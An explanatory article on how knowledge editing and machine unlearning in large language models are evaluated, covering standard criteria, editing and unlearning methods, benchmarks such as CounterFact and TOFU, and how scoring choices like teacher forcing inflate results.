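# How to judge whether a language model has been edited or has unlearned: the standard criteria and their limits

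## What an edit and a deletion are, and what they are compared with

Knowledge editing and machine unlearning change a large language model after training. Editing replaces the model's answer about a single fact, for example because the fact is out of date. Unlearning tries to remove something from the model, such as a private person's details or the text of a copyrighted book. Developers want both because retraining the model on corrected data costs too much to repeat for every outdated fact or deletion request.

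With both, developers also have to determine whether the change worked. Review papers have settled on criteria for this: efficacy, generalization, locality and portability for edits, and forget quality and retained utility for unlearning. Each criterion compares the changed model with something, but the two fields use different points of comparison.

### How a fact appears in a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for each token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. A program then picks one (often simply the most probable), adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

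$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{|a|} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer $a$, $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose a model gives "Trinity" a probability of 0.6 as the first token of its answer, and "College" a probability of 0.95 after "Trinity". The probability of the answer "Trinity College" is then 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities just because more factors are multiplied, so evaluators often take the $|a|$-th root, which here is √0.57, or about 0.75.

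Researchers describe a fact from outside the model, as a triple of subject, relation and object, written $(s, r, o)$, because the model has no table of facts that an engineer could open and correct. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use the Space Needle as an example: the subject is the tower, the relation is the city it stands in, and the object is Seattle. They turn the subject and relation into a prompt, "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and check whether the model predicts the object. Many other prompts would express the same subject and relation, so one triple corresponds to a set of questions and acceptable answers, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*.

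### The edit and its scope

An edit consists of a question and a target answer that the model does not yet give. A standard example, from *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is the question "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" The model's old answer is Trinity College, and the target answer is the University of Michigan. Written as a triple of subject, relation and object, the edit is $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$, where $o^*$ is the new object.

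Trinity College is the answer that the edit replaces, and it need not be correct. The sample code of EasyEdit, an open-source editing toolkit, lists the Illinois Institute of Technology as the ground truth for the same question. The definition of an edit does not require the new answer to be true either, and researchers often insert false facts on purpose because a model cannot have learned them in training.

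A good edit should reach some questions and leave the rest alone. Yao and colleagues state this as a rule with two cases. With $f$ for the model before the edit, $f^*$ for the model after it and $a^*$ for the target answer, the rule is:

$$f^*(q) = a^* \quad \text{for every question } q \text{ in } I$$

$$f^*(q) = f(q) \quad \text{for every question } q \text{ in } O$$

$I$ is the set of in-scope questions, such as a paraphrase of the question about Humphrey's university. $O$ is the set of out-of-scope questions, such as where somebody else studied. Under the rule, the edited model should answer out-of-scope questions as it did before the edit, even where those answers were wrong.

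The boundary of an edit's scope is less clear than the formula suggests. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define the scope as all inputs whose true answer the edit affects, including its logical consequences. If an edit makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, the correct reply to "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM" changes too. Likewise, the answer to which city Humphrey lived in as a student should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. The two-case rule fails on this question because it prescribes "University of Michigan", which is not a city, for everything in scope. Evaluators can also test the same edit against different scopes. Yao and colleagues put questions about logical consequences into a separate set with their own correct answers, while Wang and colleagues count only prompts about the same subject and relation as in scope.

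Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a question falls within an edit's scope. In one edit used by Mitchell and colleagues, the new answer classifies the ship USS Lawrence as a Gearing-class destroyer. A true-or-false question about whether the Lawrence belonged to the Paulding class is in scope even though it looks quite different from the original question, while a question that changes only the ship's name, to the USS Sumner, is out of scope.

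### Datasets and methods for editing

Most results on editing come from two datasets. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering dataset that researchers adapted for editing. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records from it, each with one fact, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. Yao and colleagues later added questions whose answers depend on the new fact, such as the one about Humphrey's city.

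Meng and colleagues built the other dataset, CounterFact, because earlier benchmarks often tested new answers to which the model already assigned a high probability. Its 21,919 records contain false statements that start with a low probability, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. A typical record also has two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for whom the old answer is correct and should not change. After the Curie edit, for example, the model should still give physics as Robert Millikan's field. ZsRE's unrelated questions cover a much wider range of topics, so they are less likely to reveal damage from an edit.

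One of the few families of methods, locate-then-edit, looks for the weights that produce a fact and rewrites them directly. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced, changes a single matrix $W$ in a middle layer. It treats $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is a vector that represents a subject, and its value is a vector that carries what the model has stored about that subject. For the Humphrey edit, ROME computes a key $k_*$ for Humphrey and searches for a value $v_*$ that leads the model to the target answer. It then solves for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ such that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, while disturbing the other key-value pairs as little as possible.

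ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), computes the changes for many facts together and, as *CaseEdit* (2025) explains, spreads them over several layers. MEMIT scales to about a hundred times more edits than other approaches at the time. *AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a null-space constraint, which allows only weight changes that give zero when multiplied by the keys of the knowledge to be preserved, so the layer's output for those keys does not change.

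MEND and RLEdit use a trained editor, a second network that learns from many sample edits how to change the language model. MEND's editor takes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the new answer would use and transforms it into a more targeted weight change. RLEdit's editor is trained by reinforcement learning and is designed for long sequences of edits.

Memory-based methods store edits separately and leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC, from Mitchell and colleagues, implements the scope rule almost directly. A classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest estimate reaches 0.5, a small separate model answers using that edit; otherwise the original model answers. GRACE stores its edits in a codebook attached to the model and adds entries over time. WISE stores its edits in a side memory and routes each question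 either there or to the original weights.

### Forget set, retain set and retrained reference

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the disputed scope of the term "machine unlearning", gives the classical definition in terms of the training data $D$. The forget set $F$ is the part of $D$ whose influence the model should lose, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is the rest. Success is judged against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on $R$ alone.

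Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so training twice on $R$ gives two different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Write $\Theta'$ for the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ for the retrained one and $\mathcal{L}$ for the distribution of each. Exact unlearning requires $\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$. Approximate unlearning, which is what nearly all work on language models aims for, requires only that the two lie close together:

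$$\text{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \leq \tau$$

The researcher chooses the tolerance $\tau$ and the measure of distance, which may compare weights or behaviour. The point of comparison is always the retrained model, because it was never trained on the forget set and so cannot contain any influence from it. The retrained model also shows how much a model can infer about the forgotten subject from the rest of the training data.

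The reference is expensive to produce, because training a large model takes millions of dollars' worth of data and computing, and a strict comparison of distributions needs many models. Guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies, which is not feasible for language models. Anyone who could afford to train the reference for a real product would deploy it instead of using unlearning.

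Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), produced a reference model with less computation by repeating only the last stage of training. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned two existing models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. To make the reference model, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the remaining authors only. This is a fair substitute for retraining from scratch as long as the invented authors are absent from the earlier stages of training. Both models are small compared with current commercial systems, as are those in most editing experiments.

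The second running example is Nikolai Abilov, one of the invented authors. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) lists a question from TOFU's forget set that asks for the notable author born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on February 7, 1952. The model must forget that the correct answer is Abilov, along with the rest of Abilov's profile.

### Methods for unlearning

Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss. The loss is high when the model gives the correct tokens a low probability. Nothing in the procedure determines when to stop, and the model's text can become incoherent. Maini and colleagues tried a variant that also keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. After two passes through the forget set, Llama-2-7B answered a question about the plans of Raven Marais, another invented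 author, with a sentence that trailed off into "running running running".

Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to avoid the answers in the forget set, and pushes less hard as their probability falls below what the original model gave them. It is milder than gradient ascent, which had a larger effect on the targeted data in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025). Its forgetting can also be incomplete. In sample answers printed in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a Phi-1.5 model often still gave the original answers after NPO, word for word or nearly so.

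Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about the forget set with a sentence such as "I do not know the answer". Maini and colleagues wrote 100 versions of that sentence and trained on them together with the normal answers for the retain set. A last group of methods disturbs internal representations, the vectors the model computes as it turns a question into an answer, so that questions on the forgotten subject produce confused or low-confidence predictions.

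### A chosen answer and a model that never saw the data

An evaluator can write down the passing answer to the Humphrey question before the edit. Out-of-scope questions are in principle just as easy to grade, because anyone can rerun the old model for comparison.

Abilov's case has no such answer key. A model that never saw his profile would still answer, and the answer might be partly right. Before Llama-2-7B had seen any of the invented authors, its answers about them scored 0.36 on ROUGE, a measure from 0 to 1 of word overlap with the correct answer; fine-tuning raised this to 0.98. Guessing is even easier on multiple-choice questions. According to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), Gemma 2 9B got well over 63 percent of such questions right without any training on the authors. In one question, about how Carmen Montenegro uses her Chilean background in her novels, the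 wrong options mention Japanese gardens and the Australian outback. A model that scored zero on questions about these authors after unlearning would resemble the retrained reference less than one that guessed.

An experiment in *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, shows the same thing with Abilov. The query combined a question about the author from Astana with one about an author in the retain set who was born in Accra. The retrained model replied that the first was renowned for historical fiction, without naming him, and correctly named the second as Adwoa Ampomah. A model trained to refuse replied to the whole query with "I'm not sure I can help with that." Neither reply contains Abilov's name, so a test that looks only for the name would pass both models. The refusal fails when compared with the retrained model's reply, and it also withholds Ampomah's name, which the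 model was supposed to keep.

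## The criteria that review papers made standard

By 2023 researchers had published many editing methods but had not compared them thoroughly under the same conditions. Yao and colleagues set out to make that comparison, so they needed scores that would work for every method. Later reviews of editing kept their main scores but differed on the rest. Reviews of unlearning from 2025 and 2026 agree that a model should lose what it learned from the forget set and keep everything else, but they agree much less on how to measure either goal.

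### Editing: three criteria and the additions

The first three criteria on the list follow from the scope rule. Efficacy, which Yao and colleagues call reliability, covers the question used for the edit, generalization covers its paraphrases, and locality covers unrelated questions. Yao and colleagues applied these criteria to ten methods, mainly on T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

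Yao and colleagues then concluded that the list was too short. Researchers often produced paraphrases by translating a question into another language and back, which changes little more than a few words. A model could pass such a test and still be unable to use the new fact. So they added portability, which covers questions such as the one about the city where Humphrey lived as a student. They also split locality into finer tests and added efficiency, the time and memory an edit takes.

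Wang and colleagues list six criteria in their survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*. Four are familiar: accuracy (their name for efficacy), generality, locality and portability. The other two, retainability and scalability, concern models that receive many edits.

Retainability is the average change in accuracy from one edit to the next. With $A_i$ for the accuracy after $i$ edits and $n$ for the number of edits, it is:

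$$\text{Ret} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(A_{i+1}-A_i) = \frac{A_n-A_1}{n-1}$$

If accuracy is 100 percent after the first edit and 60 percent after the twenty-first, retainability is −40/20, or −2 percentage points per edit. One weakness, visible in the shorter form of the formula, is that the accuracies in between cancel out. A model that fails completely after five edits and later recovers to 60 percent gets the same −2 as one that declines steadily.

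Scalability measures how much accuracy a method loses when it makes all the edits together instead of making each one alone on a fresh copy of the model. A method that falls from 98 to 49 percent loses 49 points, while one that falls from 50 to 25 percent loses 25, though both lose half their accuracy. Wang and colleagues therefore also divide the loss by the accuracy for single edits, which gives 0.5 in both cases.

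Yao and colleagues had studied the same two problems as test conditions rather than criteria. ROME, for example, performed well through 10 successive edits but had deteriorated by 100. By default, the evaluator makes one edit, tests the model and undoes the edit before trying the next. Most standard scores therefore describe a model with only one edited fact.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, kept portability and locality, added fluency, and merged efficacy and generalization into one criterion called edit success. They argued that an edit should change the underlying fact and not just one way of expressing it, so the answers to the original question and its paraphrases should change together. This goal is reasonable, but a merged score can hide how a method falls short of it. In one of the 2023 tests, T-Patcher,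 which adds a neuron to the model for each correction, reached 80 percent efficacy but only 22 percent generalization. Averaging the two scores gives 51 percent, about the same as for a method that got half right on each.

*A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) lists four general criteria: reliability, generality, locality and efficiency. Portability, which had already appeared in three lists, is not among them. The paper discusses it only under conceptual knowledge, where a new definition of a category should change which things belong to it.

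The reviews mainly discuss how tests should differ between kinds of knowledge. When a country gets a new president, a model should give the new name and still know who held the office before, so a benchmark for time-dependent facts includes questions about the past. Work on stereotypes needs a different score. One method's developers measure how often the model favours a stereotyped sentence over its opposite. The ideal result is 50 percent, because the goal is for the model to have no preference rather than to give a particular answer.

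All four reviews include efficacy, generalization and locality, although Zhang and colleagues report the first two together. Only two make efficiency a general criterion. Only Zhang and colleagues do the same for fluency, and only Wang and colleagues do so for retainability and scalability.

Reviews that use the same names for their criteria do not always assign the same questions to them. Suppose an edit concerns the president of the United States and the test question asks about the country's head of government. Wang and colleagues count this as a test of generality, whereas Yao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues count a different name for the subject as a test of portability. The choice can greatly affect a method's scores. In the 2023 tests, SERAC with GPT-J answered 90 percent of paraphrased ZsRE questions correctly, but only 18 percent of those that used another name for the subject.

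### Fluency and efficiency

Some edited models repeat themselves, or produce the target answer whenever the subject comes up. Fluency, as Zhang and colleagues measure it, is meant to detect the repetition. It is a weighted average of two entropies, one for pairs of neighbouring words and one for triples. The entropy for pairs is:

$$H_2 = -\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g)$$

Here $p(g)$ is the share of the text's word pairs that are $g$. In "running running running running" every pair is the same, so its share is 1 and the entropy is 0. Eight different words in a row form seven different pairs, each with a share of 1/7, so the entropy is $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8.

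The fluency criterion can expose a fault that the other criteria miss. In tests on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, SERAC reached 99.7 percent edit success on ZsRE but had the lowest fluency of eight methods, at 411 compared with 574 for ROME. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small separate model that SERAC uses to answer in-scope questions. A high fluency score is weaker evidence than a low one, because entropy measures only variety. Random words would score very high, and a long text can reach higher values than a short one.

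Researchers in unlearning usually treat fluency as part of retained utility. They often measure it by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For "Trinity College", with a mean of about 0.75, perplexity is about 1.3. Lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better, which is a good sign on ordinary text. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that perplexity also serves as a test of memory. Low perplexity on the forget set is a bad sign because it suggests that the model still remembers the material.

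To measure efficiency, Yao and colleagues timed ten ZsRE edits to GPT-J. MEND took half a second, SERAC 6.5 seconds and ROME about three minutes. T-Patcher, which has to train a neuron for each correction, took about half an hour.

These times leave out preparation. Training MEND's editor took more than seven hours and over 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, and training SERAC's extra components took more than 36 hours. ROME and MEMIT require statistics from a large collection of text, which can take hours to days to compute. If MEND's training is counted but ROME's preparation is not, MEND becomes faster than ROME only after about 1,400 edits. If ROME's preparation is also counted and takes seven hours or more, MEND is faster from the start. A method's efficiency therefore depends on how many edits its user expects to make.

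Comparing how much computation unlearning methods need is harder still across papers. Some researchers report running time, some count arithmetic operations, and some give GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run. Running times depend on the hardware, and theoretical operation counts often don't match actual running times. Qiu and colleagues consider it most reliable to run every method under the same conditions, but few researchers have the resources to do so. Most unlearning experiments also use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they give little direct evidence of how much computation larger models would need.

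### Unlearning: two shared goals and many metrics

Qiu and colleagues review more than 180 papers and sort the evaluation of unlearning into four classes: knowledge memorization, model utility, robustness and efficiency. Memorization tests cover both the forget set, where scores should be low, and the retain set, where they should be high. Robustness concerns whether someone can recover the information, for example with a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training.

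The survey also compares 18 benchmarks, which differ in question format and in whether their content is real or invented. Some require researchers to fine-tune the model on the material first, so that there is something to forget. The survey lists 31 papers that use TOFU, which has questions about invented authors, and 17 that use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It lists no later users for eight of the 18 benchmarks. TOFU is therefore the nearest thing to a standard test of unlearning.

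For memorization alone, Qiu and colleagues distinguish ten categories of metric. Seven apply to the finished answer: exact matching, word overlap (BLEU and ROUGE, counted separately), similarity of meaning (BERTScore), and ratings by specialized models, by people or by other language models. The other three use the probabilities behind the answer: the probability of the correct tokens, the rank of those tokens among all candidates, and the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. ROUGE is the most common, with 47 papers, followed by the truth ratio with 19.

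Two of these metrics can give opposite results for the same reply. TOFU's reference answer about Jaime Vasquez, an invented crime writer, has 23 words, and most of the words other than the name repeat details from the question. A reply that changed only the name would match 21 of the 23 words, for a ROUGE score (the share of the reference answer that the reply reproduces) of 0.91. A reply consisting only of "Jaime Vasquez" would score 2/23, or 0.09, even though it contains the name the model should have forgotten. A test that searches for the name would count the first reply as forgetting and the second as remembering.

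Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, organize the tests by purpose. Classical tests measure forgetting and utility, while adversarial tests are meant to show whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. They also rate ten families of methods as low, medium or high on utility preservation, robust forgetting and efficiency. Gradient ascent, for instance, rates low on utility preservation and high on robust forgetting and efficiency.

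The two surveys disagree about membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a text was in a model's training data. Li and colleagues include them among the adversarial tests, but Qiu and colleagues call them unsuitable for large language models because the attacks typically require training many additional models for comparison.

*Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, January 2026) lists the same concerns: forgetting, utility preservation, efficiency and robustness. However, it compares methods only on TOFU's scores for forget quality and model utility. The paper's own method, UNLEARN, comes out best on those scores, but the comparison doesn't measure how long UNLEARN takes or whether somebody could recover the forgotten knowledge.

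Xu, Du and colleagues write in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, a survey from March 2026, that researchers often underreport robustness and efficiency. According to a table in the survey, six earlier surveys all cover forgetting and utility explicitly but robustness only partially. Four of them cover efficiency partially and two minimally.

The individual marks in the table deserve some caution, since only the survey by Xu and colleagues has full coverage. Qiu and colleagues receive a "partial" for both robustness and efficiency, even though their survey gives each its own section. Every survey treats forgetting and utility as essential, while robustness and efficiency get less attention. This overall pattern is more convincing than the individual marks, and the comparison by Lizzo and Heck fits it.

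### How the names match

Different authors use different names for the same criterion, and the usual scores vary in kind.

| Criterion | Other names | What it asks | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Reliability, accuracy, rewrite accuracy; part of edit success | Does the edited model give the target answer to the question used for the edit? | Percentage of edits |
| Generalization | Generality; part of edit success | Does it give the target answer to paraphrases? | Percentage of paraphrases |
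| Locality | Specificity | Do answers to unrelated questions stay the same? | Percentage of unchanged answers |
| Portability | Robust generalization | Can the model answer questions that need the new fact but do not ask for it directly? | Percentage of correct answers |
| Retainability | Sequential editing | Does accuracy hold up as edits follow one another? | Average change in accuracy per edit |
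| Scalability | Batch or mass editing | Do many simultaneous edits work as well as single ones? | Accuracy lost |
| Fluency | Generative capacity | Does the model still write varied, readable text? | Entropy of word pairs and triples; perplexity |
| Forget quality | Forgetting effectiveness, forget degree; low memorization of the forget set | Has the model lost the forget set? | Word overlap or accuracy on the forget set; a p-value in TOFU |
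| Retained utility | Model utility, utility preservation | Does the model still perform well on what it was meant to keep? | Accuracy on the retain set and general benchmarks; a combined score in TOFU |
| Robustness | Robust forgetting, adversarial evaluation | Does the information stay hidden when somebody tries to recover it? | Forget-set score after an attack |
| Efficiency | Computational cost | How much time and memory does the change take? | Seconds, GPU-hours, gigabytes |

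### What a shared list gains and loses

A shared list of criteria makes it harder to report only a method's strengths. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J on CounterFact, efficacy reached 99.9 percent, but only 1 percent of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. The efficacy score alone could have made the method look nearly perfect.

Shared scores also let researchers compare results across papers. Two years later, Salehoof and colleagues summarized the main editing methods by reprinting the 2023 results for efficacy, generalization and locality. They did not do this for methods for particular kinds of knowledge, such as commonsense or social knowledge, because researchers had tested those methods on datasets that do not overlap.

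Two scores with the same name aren't comparable if their calculations or test questions differ. On most datasets, Zhang and colleagues report locality as the percentage of unchanged answers, where higher is better. On one dataset about sentiment, they use a distance between the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, where lower is better. Efficacy has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on which edits to test, especially when the answers are long.

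The greater danger is that researchers come to define success as passing a convenient test. Sanitation, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues use to test the erasure of private information, contains questions such as what John Smith's address is. A model succeeds if it answers "I don't know". It therefore passes if it still holds the address but has learned to refuse, and fails if it has lost the address and makes up another. ROME's 85 percent edit success on this dataset measures how often the edited model refuses and doesn't show how many addresses were erased.

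Researchers disagree about what a successful reply should look like. Qiu and colleagues report that some only require the model to avoid the forgotten content, some want an explicit "I don't know", and others want a reply like that of the retrained reference. A model that names the wrong author when asked about the man from Astana meets the first requirement but not the second, and whether it meets the third depends on what the retrained reference would answer. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from giving out addresses may reasonably prefer refusals, but a score for refusals can't show that the data no longer influences the model.

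Reviews can also spread mistakes about the scores. Lizzo and Heck describe TOFU's forget quality as a comparison between the unlearned model and the original one, and they count a high p-value as success. By that description, a model that had forgotten nothing would get the best score. The score makes sense only as a comparison with the retrained reference, which is how Xu and colleagues describe it. Li and colleagues write that a lower truth ratio indicates better forgetting, but their formula divides the probability of wrong answers by that of the correct one, so the ratio rises as the correct answer becomes less likely. Treating a low ratio as success would therefore favor models that still remember the correct answer.

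## Testing whether the model gives the new answer

After the Humphrey edit, the model should answer "University of Michigan" to the original question and to paraphrases such as "Where did Watts Humphrey go to university?" The result of this check depends heavily on the test procedure. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested GRACE with Llama-3-8B on one set of questions and measured an efficacy of 99.9 percent under the usual procedure and 1.8 percent under a stricter one.

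### The formulas

Efficacy is the share of edits for which the edited model's most probable answer is the target answer:

$$\text{Efficacy} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(q,\,a^*)\in E}\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_a P^*(a\mid q)=a^*\right]$$

$E$ is the set of edits, $P^*$ is the probability that the edited model gives an answer, and $\arg\max_a$ picks the answer for which this probability is highest. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Generalization has the same form, with the set of paraphrases $N(E)$ in place of $E$:

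$$\text{Generalization} = \frac{1}{|N(E)|}\sum_{(q',\,a^*)\in N(E)}\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_a P^*(a\mid q')=a^*\right]$$

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines efficacy as the share of edit questions to which the model gives the target answer, and generalization as the same share for paraphrases of those questions. If a model gives the target answer to 170 of 200 edit questions and 240 of 400 paraphrases, its efficacy is 85 percent and its generalization is 60 percent.

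No program can compare all possible answers to find the most probable one, so evaluators replace the $\arg\max$ with various computable substitutes.

### Checking that the model was wrong

An edit can't correct an answer that was already right, so the evaluator should test the unedited model on the same questions first. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama-2-7B on three common datasets. Before any edit, accuracy was 37 percent on ZsRE, 47 percent on a set of facts recently added to Wikidata, and 61 percent on WikiBio, a set of biographies. After editing with FT-L, a form of fine-tuning that limits how far the weights can move, accuracy on WikiBio was 67 percent. That score alone overstates the edit's effect, because the method gained only about 5 of the 39 points available.

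Huang and colleagues then built HalluEditBench, a benchmark that contains only questions the unedited model gets wrong, so efficacy before editing is 0 percent. They took 143,557 triples from Wikidata, dropped those with more than one correct object, turned the rest into questions and kept the ones each model answered incorrectly. This left more than 12,000 errors for each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, from which they sampled about 2,000 per model.

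Some methods do much worse when they are tested only on questions the model originally got wrong. FT-M, which fine-tunes one layer on the target answer, had scored almost 100 percent on all three older datasets, but it corrected only about 60 percent of the errors in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Part of the drop may come from the choice of questions, since keeping only those the model gets wrong probably selects more obscure facts.

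The filter doesn't cover paraphrases. Unedited models answered some paraphrases correctly despite failing the original question, so their generalization scores were above zero before any edit. GRACE had the highest overall efficacy of the seven methods, but it did worse on paraphrases than the unedited model. An evaluator who looked only at the score after the edit would miss this drop.

### Rules for marking an answer

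The cheapest rule requires no generated text. The evaluator computes the probabilities of the target answer and the old answer, and counts the edit as a success if the target answer is more probable. In logarithms, the margin between them is:

$$\Delta = \log P^*(a^*\mid q)-\log P^*(a_{\text{old}}\mid q)$$

A positive margin shows only that the target answer is more probable than one alternative. Suppose the edited model gives "University of Michigan" a probability of 0.28, Trinity College 0.10 and Stanford University 0.50. The edit passes, but the model is most likely to answer "Stanford University". A very large margin is not necessarily good either. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, found that edited models often give the target answer a disproportionately high probability, which hinders them on harder questions that call for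 a different answer.

Another rule scores an answer by the share of tokens that match the target answer, position by position, so wrong answers can get partial credit. If the target is "University of Michigan" and each word is one token, "University of Chicago" matches two of the three tokens and scores 67 percent.

Exact match gives no partial credit, and it can reject correct answers. It rejects "The University of Michigan" if the evaluator does not strip the article, and it rejects a correct answer given in a full sentence. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, use a more flexible rule: the model's output, up to 50 tokens long, must contain the target answer and must not contain the old one. They chose it because some edited models start with the new answer and then return to the old one. This rule can also reject correct answers,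 such as "Humphrey attended the University of Michigan, not Trinity College", because they mention the old answer.

Finally, the evaluator can have a second language model judge the reply. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the target answer and the reply, and had it mark the reply correct or incorrect. A judge can accept synonyms and whole sentences while rejecting a reply that adds something false. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) instead uses a judge that gives scores from 0 to 5. The judge gave a 0 to one reply that began with the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one.

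Judges cost more to run, and their scores depend on their instructions. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, also object to the length of the text that judges receive. Target answers usually have fewer than five tokens, while common test templates allow up to 512, so most of what the judge evaluates may have little to do with the edit.

### How teacher forcing raises the score

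Evaluators can use token matching with either free generation or teacher forcing. In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier words. In teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier words before each prediction, even if the model would have written something else.

Take an edit whose target answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and assume that each word is one token. The edit has not worked, and the model still begins its answer with "Harvard". Teacher forcing produces the following result:

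| Words supplied after the question | Correct next word | Model's prediction | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Massachusetts | Harvard | No |
| Massachusetts | Institute | Institute | Yes |
| Massachusetts Institute | of | of | Yes |
| Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology | Yes |

The model scores 75 percent, though in free generation it would write "Harvard University" and match none of the four words. It got the first word wrong, which is the only word that distinguishes the new answer from the old one. The other three show only that it can complete the name of a well-known university, which it could do before the edit.

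The teacher-forced score is:

$$S_{\text{TF}}=\frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a^*|}\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_t P^*(t\mid q,\,a^*_{<i})=a^*_i\right]$$

In free generation, the model's own tokens $\hat a_{<i}$ replace the correct ones $a^*_{<i}$:

$$\hat a_i=\arg\max_t P^*(t\mid q,\,\hat a_{<i})$$

In free generation, an early mistake affects everything that follows. Teacher forcing is faster because, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, a single pass through the model yields predictions for all the tokens of the answer. Free generation requires a new pass for each token. Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, so the evaluator never sees what the model would have written next.

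Gu and colleagues scored the same edits in several ways. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, questions from ZsRE and three recent methods, including UltraEdit, which is meant for very large numbers of edits. Efficacy was as follows, in percent:

| Model | Teacher forcing | Free generation, exact match | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
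| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

Teacher forcing raises the unedited model's score too, from 18 to 46 percent. Some of an unedited model's measured accuracy may therefore come from the scoring method and not from knowledge of the answer. For the same reason, a stricter test can lower an edited model's score more than it lowers the improvement over the unedited model. AlphaEdit, for example, gains 50 points over the unedited model under teacher forcing and 60 under free generation with exact match.

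RLEdit's judge score is 14 points below its exact-match score, even though an exact match should also pass the judge. This is probably because the judge received longer outputs, including whatever the model wrote after the answer.

### The Mirage study

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether near-perfect published scores would carry over to ordinary question answering. They compiled a benchmark, QAEdit, from three datasets: 3,610 real Google searches from Natural Questions, 11,313 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA. GPT-4 wrote paraphrases of the questions. In one record, the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the paraphrase is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" and the target answer is Horacio Coppola.

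The study tested six methods (FT-M, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE) on Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but MEND would not run on Llama-3-8B. For each model, the study used only the QAEdit questions that the model had failed before editing, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model. It also used 10,000 records each from ZsRE and CounterFact.

Yang and colleagues tested each edited model in two ways. The usual procedure presents the question alone, applies teacher forcing, cuts the output to the length of the target answer and counts matching tokens. The stricter one, which they call WILD, adds the instruction "Please answer the question" before the question. The model then generates freely until it produces a stop token, such as a full stop or a line break, and GPT-4o-mini judges the result.

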